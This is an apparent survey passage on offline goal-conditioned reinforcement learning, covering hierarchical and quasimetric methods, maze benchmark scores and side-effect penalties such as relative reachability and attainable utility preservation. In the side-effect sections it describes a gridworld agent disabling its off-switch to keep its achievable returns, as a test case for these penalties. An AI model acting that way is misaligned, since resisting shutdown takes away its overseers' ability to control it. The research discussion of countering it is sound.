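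HIQL makes this comparison easier by splitting the policy in two. A high-level policy proposes a state to reach in k steps, and a low-level policy chooses actions that lead there. Both policies imitate the data, giving more weight to moves that raised the value. The high-level policy compares states k steps apart, whose values differ more. At k = 25, moving from 100 to 75 steps from the goal raises the value by 0.105, far more than the error in the example. But at 500 steps from the goal, 25 steps of progress raise the value by only 0.0019, and the comparison is again little better than guessing.

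Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested which of HIQL's two policies fails. They kept the low-level policy and replaced the high-level one with a program that always set the next maze cell on the shortest route as the subgoal. HIQL had succeeded in less than 20% of attempts in many of the eight mazes they tried, but with the program's subgoals it succeeded in about 90%.

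They then followed near-optimal trips of 250 to 2,000 steps and checked how often the learned value was higher k steps later, as it should be, with k = 25 for the ant and k = 100 for the humanoid. The learned values matched the true ones close to the goal but rose and fell irregularly farther away. Averaged over each trip, the order was correct in only 71% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Every wrong comparison trains the high-level policy to prefer a subgoal that leads away from the goal.

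The proposed remedy, OTA, changes how the high-level value function learns. Ordinary temporal-difference learning updates a state's value from the state recorded one step later. OTA updates it from the state n steps later and gives a reward of −1 for the whole stretch. With n = 20, a goal 2,000 steps away is 100 updates away. The value also flattens more slowly as the distance d to the goal grows, because it depends on γ^(d/n) instead of γ^d.

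Raising γ would slow the flattening by the same amount, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Ahn and colleagues trained HIQL with γ replaced by its n-th root, 0.9995 for n = 20. This did not help in the two ant mazes:

| Ant maze and data | HIQL | HIQL with γ raised | OTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, exploration | 4% | 3% | 75% |
| Giant, short trips | 2% | 0% | 37% |

The errors that build up over hundreds of one-step updates are therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the flat curve. OTA shortens this chain of updates, and MQE's multistep targets do the same within a quasimetric network.

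OTA raised the share of correctly ordered comparisons to between 89% and 97%. This share is only a rough guide to success. In the giant ant maze with short trips, it rose from 91% to 94% while success rose from 2% to 37%. Increasing n improved the ordering up to a point and then made it worse, because long stretches lose details of the route.

Undiscounted distances avoid the flat curve, because goals 100 and 101 steps away differ by a full step. Ahn and colleagues replaced HIQL's values with QRL's distances in the same hierarchy. In the giant ant maze with long trips, success rose from 65% to 76%, about the same as OTA's 77%. For the humanoid in the giant maze, QRL's distances gave 12%, no better than HIQL's values, while OTA reached 92%. When a robot arm had to move two cubes using images, QRL's distances gave 6% and OTA 65%. Ahn and colleagues attribute these low scores to the two opposing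 terms in QRL's loss, which are hard to balance when the state has many dimensions.

### Learning long routes from halves

Transitive RL (2025) shortens the chain of updates further by joining two half-routes into a whole one. In a deterministic environment, the value of a route is the product of the values of its parts, because γ^(a+b) = γ^a · γ^b. The method moves the estimate for a pair of states towards the highest such product over possible waypoints. Starting from single steps, ten rounds of doubling are enough for a route of 1,000 steps.

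Choosing the best waypoint also selects for false short cuts. If the critic wrongly puts X and Y 2 steps apart, the product through them will be the largest for every pair of states that can use the link. Transitive RL therefore considers only waypoints that lie between the two states on a recorded trajectory, and it uses a softened maximum so that a single overestimate counts for less. As a result, it relies more on the network's generalisation to combine different trajectories.

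The results so far are mixed. In a large maze for a point-like agent, *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports 33% success for Transitive RL and 50% for the newer DCRL. One imitation baseline reached 71% in the same maze, so learning a better value was not the most useful approach there. On one humanoid task in a large maze, none of the 13 methods compared exceeded 9%.

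### Choosing the next action

Subgoals and longer updates help an agent choose a direction, but the low-level policy still has to compare individual actions. Zemtsov and colleagues address this with Dual Advantage Fields (DAF), which represents the value as the inner product of a state vector ψ(s) and a goal vector φ(g). An action shifts the state vector, so its effect on the value is the inner product of that shift with φ(g). A separate network learns the average shift that each action causes, so the agent does not have to subtract two nearly equal values.

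In one illustration of the benefit, an arm has to pick up a cube and place it elsewhere. When the gripper was near the cube but had not yet grasped it, OTA's subgoals pointed towards the cube's final position, while DAF's pointed towards the cube. The same difficulty made the rollout-averaged cost fail on the cube task in Yu and Ye's experiments.

On nine OGBench tasks, DAF beat a critic that learned action values directly from the same kind of vectors by 7 to 41 percentage points. Keeping DAF's vectors and hierarchy but choosing actions in the conventional way lowered average success by 45 points. How an agent turns a distance into actions can therefore matter as much as the distance. However, an error that rotates DAF's goal vector can reverse the ranking of the actions.

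### Scores in the same mazes

The table below compares success rates, in percent, for the three main families of 2024 methods and one of the strongest later results for each maze. The figures for QRL, contrastive RL and HIQL were published with OGBench, except those for the humanoid, which come from Zheng and colleagues. Each score is an average over five start-goal pairs.

| Robot, maze and data | QRL | Contrastive RL | HIQL | Strong later result |
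|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, giant, long trips | 68 | 27 | 46 | 82 (Eik-QRL with subgoals) |
| Point, giant, short trips | 50 | 0 | 0 | 73 (Eik-QRL with subgoals) |
| Ant, giant, long trips | 14 | 16 | 65 | 77 (OTA, ReQRL) |
| Ant, giant, short trips | 0 | 0 | 2 | 47 (Eik-HiQRL) |
| Ant, large, exploration | 0 | 0 | 4 | 92 (GAS) |
| Ant, teleporters, exploration | 2 | 20 | 34 | 50 (TMD) |
| Humanoid, giant, long trips | 0 | 1 | 12 | 92 (OTA) |
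| Humanoid, giant, short trips | 0 | 2 | 3 | 83 (GAS) |

In 2024, the quasimetric method (QRL) was clearly the best for the point, whose state is two coordinates. For legged robots, the hierarchical method was best as long as the recorded trips were long. Contrastive RL did better than QRL with teleporters, where QRL treats a lucky jump as a reliable step. None of the three methods could cross the giant ant maze after training on short trips.

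By 2026, most of these mazes had gone from nearly impossible to mostly solved. The figures for GAS and ReQRL are from October 2026. Apart from TMD, every method in the last column uses subgoals or plans over a graph of recorded states. GAS is similar to the 2019 graph search. MQE, which uses a single critic and a single policy, reached 35% for the ant and 26.5% for the humanoid in the giant mazes with short trips. These scores are well below those of the best methods with subgoals but far above the 2024 scores.

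The last column combines results from several papers, and each paper's own method was tuned more carefully than its rivals, so differences of 10 points between papers mean little. Tuning alone is unlikely to explain improvements from 3% to 83% or from 4% to 92%, and several independent groups obtained gains of this size.

Results on the teleporter mazes have improved less. With short trips and an ant, Zemtsov and colleagues measured success rates of 50% for DAF and 38% for both HIQL and OTA, while Giammarino and Qureshi reported 60% for Eik-HiQRL. Longer updates and subgoals do not help an agent distinguish a jump that succeeded by luck from one that works reliably.

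Manipulating objects is even harder for offline methods. Zemtsov and colleagues report that DAF, the best method in their comparison, succeeded in 81% of attempts in a scene with a drawer, a window and buttons, but in only 17% when arranging three cubes and 3% when arranging four. In the same year, C-Slerp learned to build towers of eight cubes in simulation. C-Slerp collects its own data, so it can practise grasps and placements that may be too rare in a fixed set of recordings, though the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

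## What a correct step distance leaves unspecified

An agent that knew the exact number of steps from every state to its goal would take the fastest route, whatever it broke on the way. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to get from one point to another as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. If the path through the vase takes 8 steps and the path around it takes 10, an agent with the exact distance breaks the vase. A discounted distance also sets how much risk a faster trip is worth, as in the 40% gamble, but it still doesn't account for damage to the vase.

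When a harmful route and a harmless one take the same number of steps, a correct step distance does not favour the harmless one. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. An agent trained only to reach the goal left the dish alone most of the time, but its reward did not favour doing so.

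### Giving each step its own cost

Both regression and quasimetric learning can include costs other than time. Hartikainen and colleagues define their distance with a general cost c(s, s′) for each step, which could include the effort of an action, and then set it to 1 everywhere. With other costs, the training label for two moments in a trajectory is the sum of the costs between them instead of the number of steps. In quasimetric reinforcement learning, c is the upper limit on the distance across one recorded transition, so a higher c for a step that breaks something allows a longer distance across that step.

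If the step through the vase counts as 5 steps, the short path has length 7 + 5 = 12, and the agent takes the 10-step path around it. If the way around took 13 steps, the agent would break the vase again. Counting that step as 5 therefore makes keeping the vase intact worth four extra steps. Recordings of states and actions do not contain this number, so someone has to choose it and mark which recorded transitions broke something.

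Distances cannot be negative, so a quasimetric can penalise a step but cannot reward one, such as watering a plant on the way to the goal. Contrastive methods cannot represent step penalties unless the discount factor varies from step to step, because their scores depend only on when and how often the agent reaches the goal.

A penalty must also be paired with an incentive to act. In tests reported in *RLVP* (2026), training on a penalty without any reward for the outcome led to inaction and zero success in every run. Adding penalties to a step distance is safer in this respect, because each step of standing still adds 1 to the total. At γ = 0.99, however, the discounted total for standing still forever is only 100, so the agent will stand still rather than take any route with a higher discounted total.

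### What a goal picture fixes

Including an intact vase in the goal state solves part of the problem without having to set a penalty for breaking it. If the agent cannot repair a broken vase, a path that breaks it never reaches the goal, so its distance is infinite. But this protects only what the goal records. If the goal is a photograph of a tidy kitchen, it covers the cups on the counter but not those in the next room, and it may not show whether the oven is off.

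The photograph also fixes details that the user does not care about. Suppose someone wants a drawer closed and shows a robot last week's photograph, in which the drawer is closed and a mug stands on the table. The mug is now in the dishwasher. A robot that minimises the exact distance to this photograph closes the drawer, puts the mug back on the table and moves its arm into the pictured pose.

Some irrelevant details are harmless. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) describes a goal by its exact distances from all other states. The paper proves that this list of distances is enough to act optimally, and that two images of the same underlying state have identical lists, provided that no image can come from two different states. Flickering light therefore has no effect on the list, but the mug does because the robot can move it.

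Describing the same goal more accurately does not necessarily help the agent reach it, either. Sakib and colleagues computed these lists exactly from maze maps and compared them with learned versions. Over five tasks with one algorithm, average success was 48% with the exact lists and 51% with the learned ones. In a large ant maze, adding features of the ant's own position to its observations raised success from 32% to 84%.

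Researchers often avoid irrelevant details by choosing the goal's coordinates by hand. In the OGBench ant mazes, each observation has 29 numbers, two of which give the ant's position, according to *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026). The ant succeeds if it gets within 1 unit of the goal position, whatever its posture and speed. Hartikainen and colleagues note that earlier work on relabelled goals also used a few hand-picked numbers, such as an object's location. The method they compared theirs against used goals of 3 numbers, while their own goals were images of 3,072 numbers.

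Hand-picked coordinates can leave out too much, so an ant with a position goal may arrive on its back. Position goals can also break the triangle inequality. Suppose the ant can get from A to B in 10 steps if it lands on its back and in 15 if it stays upright, and that righting itself takes 5 steps. From B, an upright ant needs 10 steps to reach C. The shortest distances from A to B and from B to C are then both 10, so a quasimetric over positions can be at most 20 from A to C, although the trip through B takes 25 steps.

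### Tasks that do not end in a state

Some tasks are not about reaching a state. Keeping a room between 18 and 22 degrees is still easy to express with goals, because every state within the range can count as a goal and the agent is penalized only for time spent outside it. Staying out of a flower bed is harder, because the final state may not show whether the robot crossed the bed. This task can be expressed as a goal only if the state includes a marker that records whether the robot has ever entered the bed.

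*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) cites a proof that such an expanded state can turn any reward-maximisation problem into a goal-reaching one, but notes that the state can be difficult to design. The user then has to express their wishes through the design of the state instead of the reward.

Running has no final state either, so Hartikainen and colleagues had a simulated user keep moving the goal further away. The learned distance rewarded the robot for reaching the current goal quickly, but only the simulated user's 100 choices pushed it to go further. If the goal had stayed fixed, a robot that reached it early would have gained nothing by continuing past it. The simulated user compared only how far the robot had travelled, so a gait that damaged a joint would have scored as well as a smooth one that travelled the same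 distance.

Another option is to make speed part of the goal. Wantlin and colleagues expanded the goals for a simulated ant to include the position of its torso and its linear and angular velocity. Their agent could then imitate ants that had learned to run forward, jump or flip from ordinary rewards, and came closer to those ants' performance than two earlier methods did.

### Penalising lost options

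An agent can also use reachability to limit the damage it does, by losing reward when it makes other states harder to reach. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the trip takes. The successor distance is the negative logarithm of this quantity. They compare the current state x with a baseline state b, which represents what would have happened otherwise, and subtract β times the following penalty from the task reward:

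(1/n) Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0),

where the sum runs over all n states s. This average loss is called relative reachability.

A room with 20 positions and two vases, each intact or broken, has 80 states. At γ = 1, breaking one vase leaves 40 states reachable and gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both leaves 20 and gives 0.75. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline state, is 1 in both cases, so an agent that has to break one vase incurs no further penalty for breaking the other. In the earlier example of 8 steps versus 10, a single penalty of 0.5 makes the agent go around the vase if β is above 4.

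The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent in the sushi world took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. A goal photograph that showed the dish on the belt could have the same effect.

Another baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing since the start. In a second gridworld, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it broke. With discounted reachability and this baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step avoided both problems, as long as the penalty also counted delayed effects.

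With this stepwise baseline, relative reachability performed almost perfectly in both worlds and in a third, where the agent had to push a box aside without wedging it into a corner. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. A suitable β therefore exists, but the experiments provide no way to find it without that measure.

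Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise the idea from reaching states to earning arbitrary rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For an action a in state s, it subtracts

λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where Qᵢ is the best achievable return under the i-th auxiliary reward and ∅ means doing nothing. The absolute value penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain this choice with an agent that is about to be shut down. Disabling the off-switch would increase the returns it could still achieve, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it.

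They tested the method with 30 random rewards in five gridworlds:

| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Disabling the off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Returning a rescued vase to the belt | passes | fails | passes |
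| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

Relative reachability used the do-nothing-since-the-start baseline here. Turner and colleagues expect it would also pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and the absolute value. The table is therefore stronger evidence for those two choices than for replacing states with rewards. In a version that learned without a model of the environment, five random rewards were enough. With λ above 1, however, the agent never reached the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and cut off every auxiliary return.

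### Larger worlds and objections

Relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead used a single auxiliary reward, learned from random exploration, in a game with billions of states. Side effects fell to 28% of their level without a penalty in one task and to 39% in another, where the agent also earned 11% more reward. They fell only to about 75% in a third task and to 63% in a fourth, where the agent earned less reward. When the penalty's weight was high enough, the agent stopped moving.

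*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) derives a similar penalty from the idea that the user may want something else done afterwards. The agent earns extra reward for the average of E[γᴺ] over possible future goals, counting only what it could also have achieved if it had done nothing. In a deterministic world, this gives the same incentives as relative reachability. In the tests small enough to compute the values exactly, the agent avoided every side effect. When a neural network estimated the values, the agent still caused about one side effect per episode in a puzzle with three boxes, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

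Learned distances could supply such estimates, but underestimating the distance from "vase broken" to "vase intact" would make the damage look reversible and remove the penalty. QRL could make this mistake if only one repair attempt in ten succeeded, because it treats a lucky transition as a reliable step.

Other objections apply even if every value is exact. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives an example against the stepwise baseline. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the stepwise baseline adds no penalty for leaving the door open. The paper therefore returns to comparing with inaction since the start, which can again reward an agent for undoing its work.

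Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, conclude that no existing baseline separates good undoing from bad. They add that doing nothing is a dangerous baseline for an agent driving a car. In their example of a chemical plant penalized by the mass of its waste, the agent would choose a small amount of toxic waste over a large amount of oxygen, and changing the penalty's weight would not help. Tuning that weight is also risky, because a small reduction can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address this risk by adjusting the weight automatically after each observed failure or success.

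Another objection, made in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that the future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. If a robot locks a door it has the key to, it can still go everywhere, but a person without a key cannot. Krakovna and colleagues suggested in 2018 that weights learned from human feedback could make some states count more than others, but this again requires someone to specify what matters.

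### Choosing the goal better

People can also express a goal without photographing it. In the robot-hand experiment, ten choices among pictures of the hand's own attempts were enough. The goal is achievable because the hand has already reached it, but every detail in the chosen picture still becomes part of the goal.

Wantlin and colleagues infer the goal from a single demonstration. Their agent practises without rewards or demonstrations. It chooses rarely visited states as goals and learns to reach them with a contrastive critic. A second network learns from these attempts to predict which goal a trajectory was aiming for. Given a demonstration, the agent uses this network to infer the goal, then pursues it without further training.

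Taking the state that the demonstrator visited most often would be simpler, but that state may just be easy to reach. Their method therefore uses

p(g | τ) ∝ p(g) · exp(Σ r_g − log Z_g),

where τ is the demonstration, Σ r_g is the reward it would collect if g were the goal, and Z_g is larger for goals that are easy to collect reward for. Suppose a demonstration collects 6 in a hallway and 3 on a balcony, and log Z is 5 for the hallway and 1 for the balcony. The totals are 1 and 2, so if both goals were equally likely beforehand, the balcony is now e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the hallway.

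The method imitated demonstrators better than the competing methods did in simulated reaching, pushing and walking tasks, but the demonstrators were trained policies, not people. Wantlin and colleagues also note that not every reward can be expressed as a goal. A single goal specifies little about the route. If it contains only a position, the method makes the same inference from a demonstrator who carefully walks around a vase as from one who walks through it.

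A written instruction can leave out the mug and the pose of the arm. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot model with a contrastive critic whose goals are instructions instead of future states. All the steps of a recording share one instruction, so the usual method of drawing a random future state as the goal does not work. *PRTS* instead gives step t in a recording of length T the weight γ^(T−t). At γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.90 for a step 10 steps before the end and 0.37 for one 100 steps before. The model learns to match each instruction with steps in proportion to these weights, so its score should rise as the task nears completion. Negative examples come from recordings of other tasks.

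The paper reports better results than earlier models on four simulated benchmarks and 14 real-world tasks, with the largest gains on long tasks, tasks with a lot of physical contact and unfamiliar instructions. But the weights depend on speed. Suppose two people carry a full glass to a table under the same instruction, one carefully in 100 steps and the other carelessly in 50. The first step has a weight of 0.37 in the careful recording and 0.61 in the careless one, so training favours the careless start.
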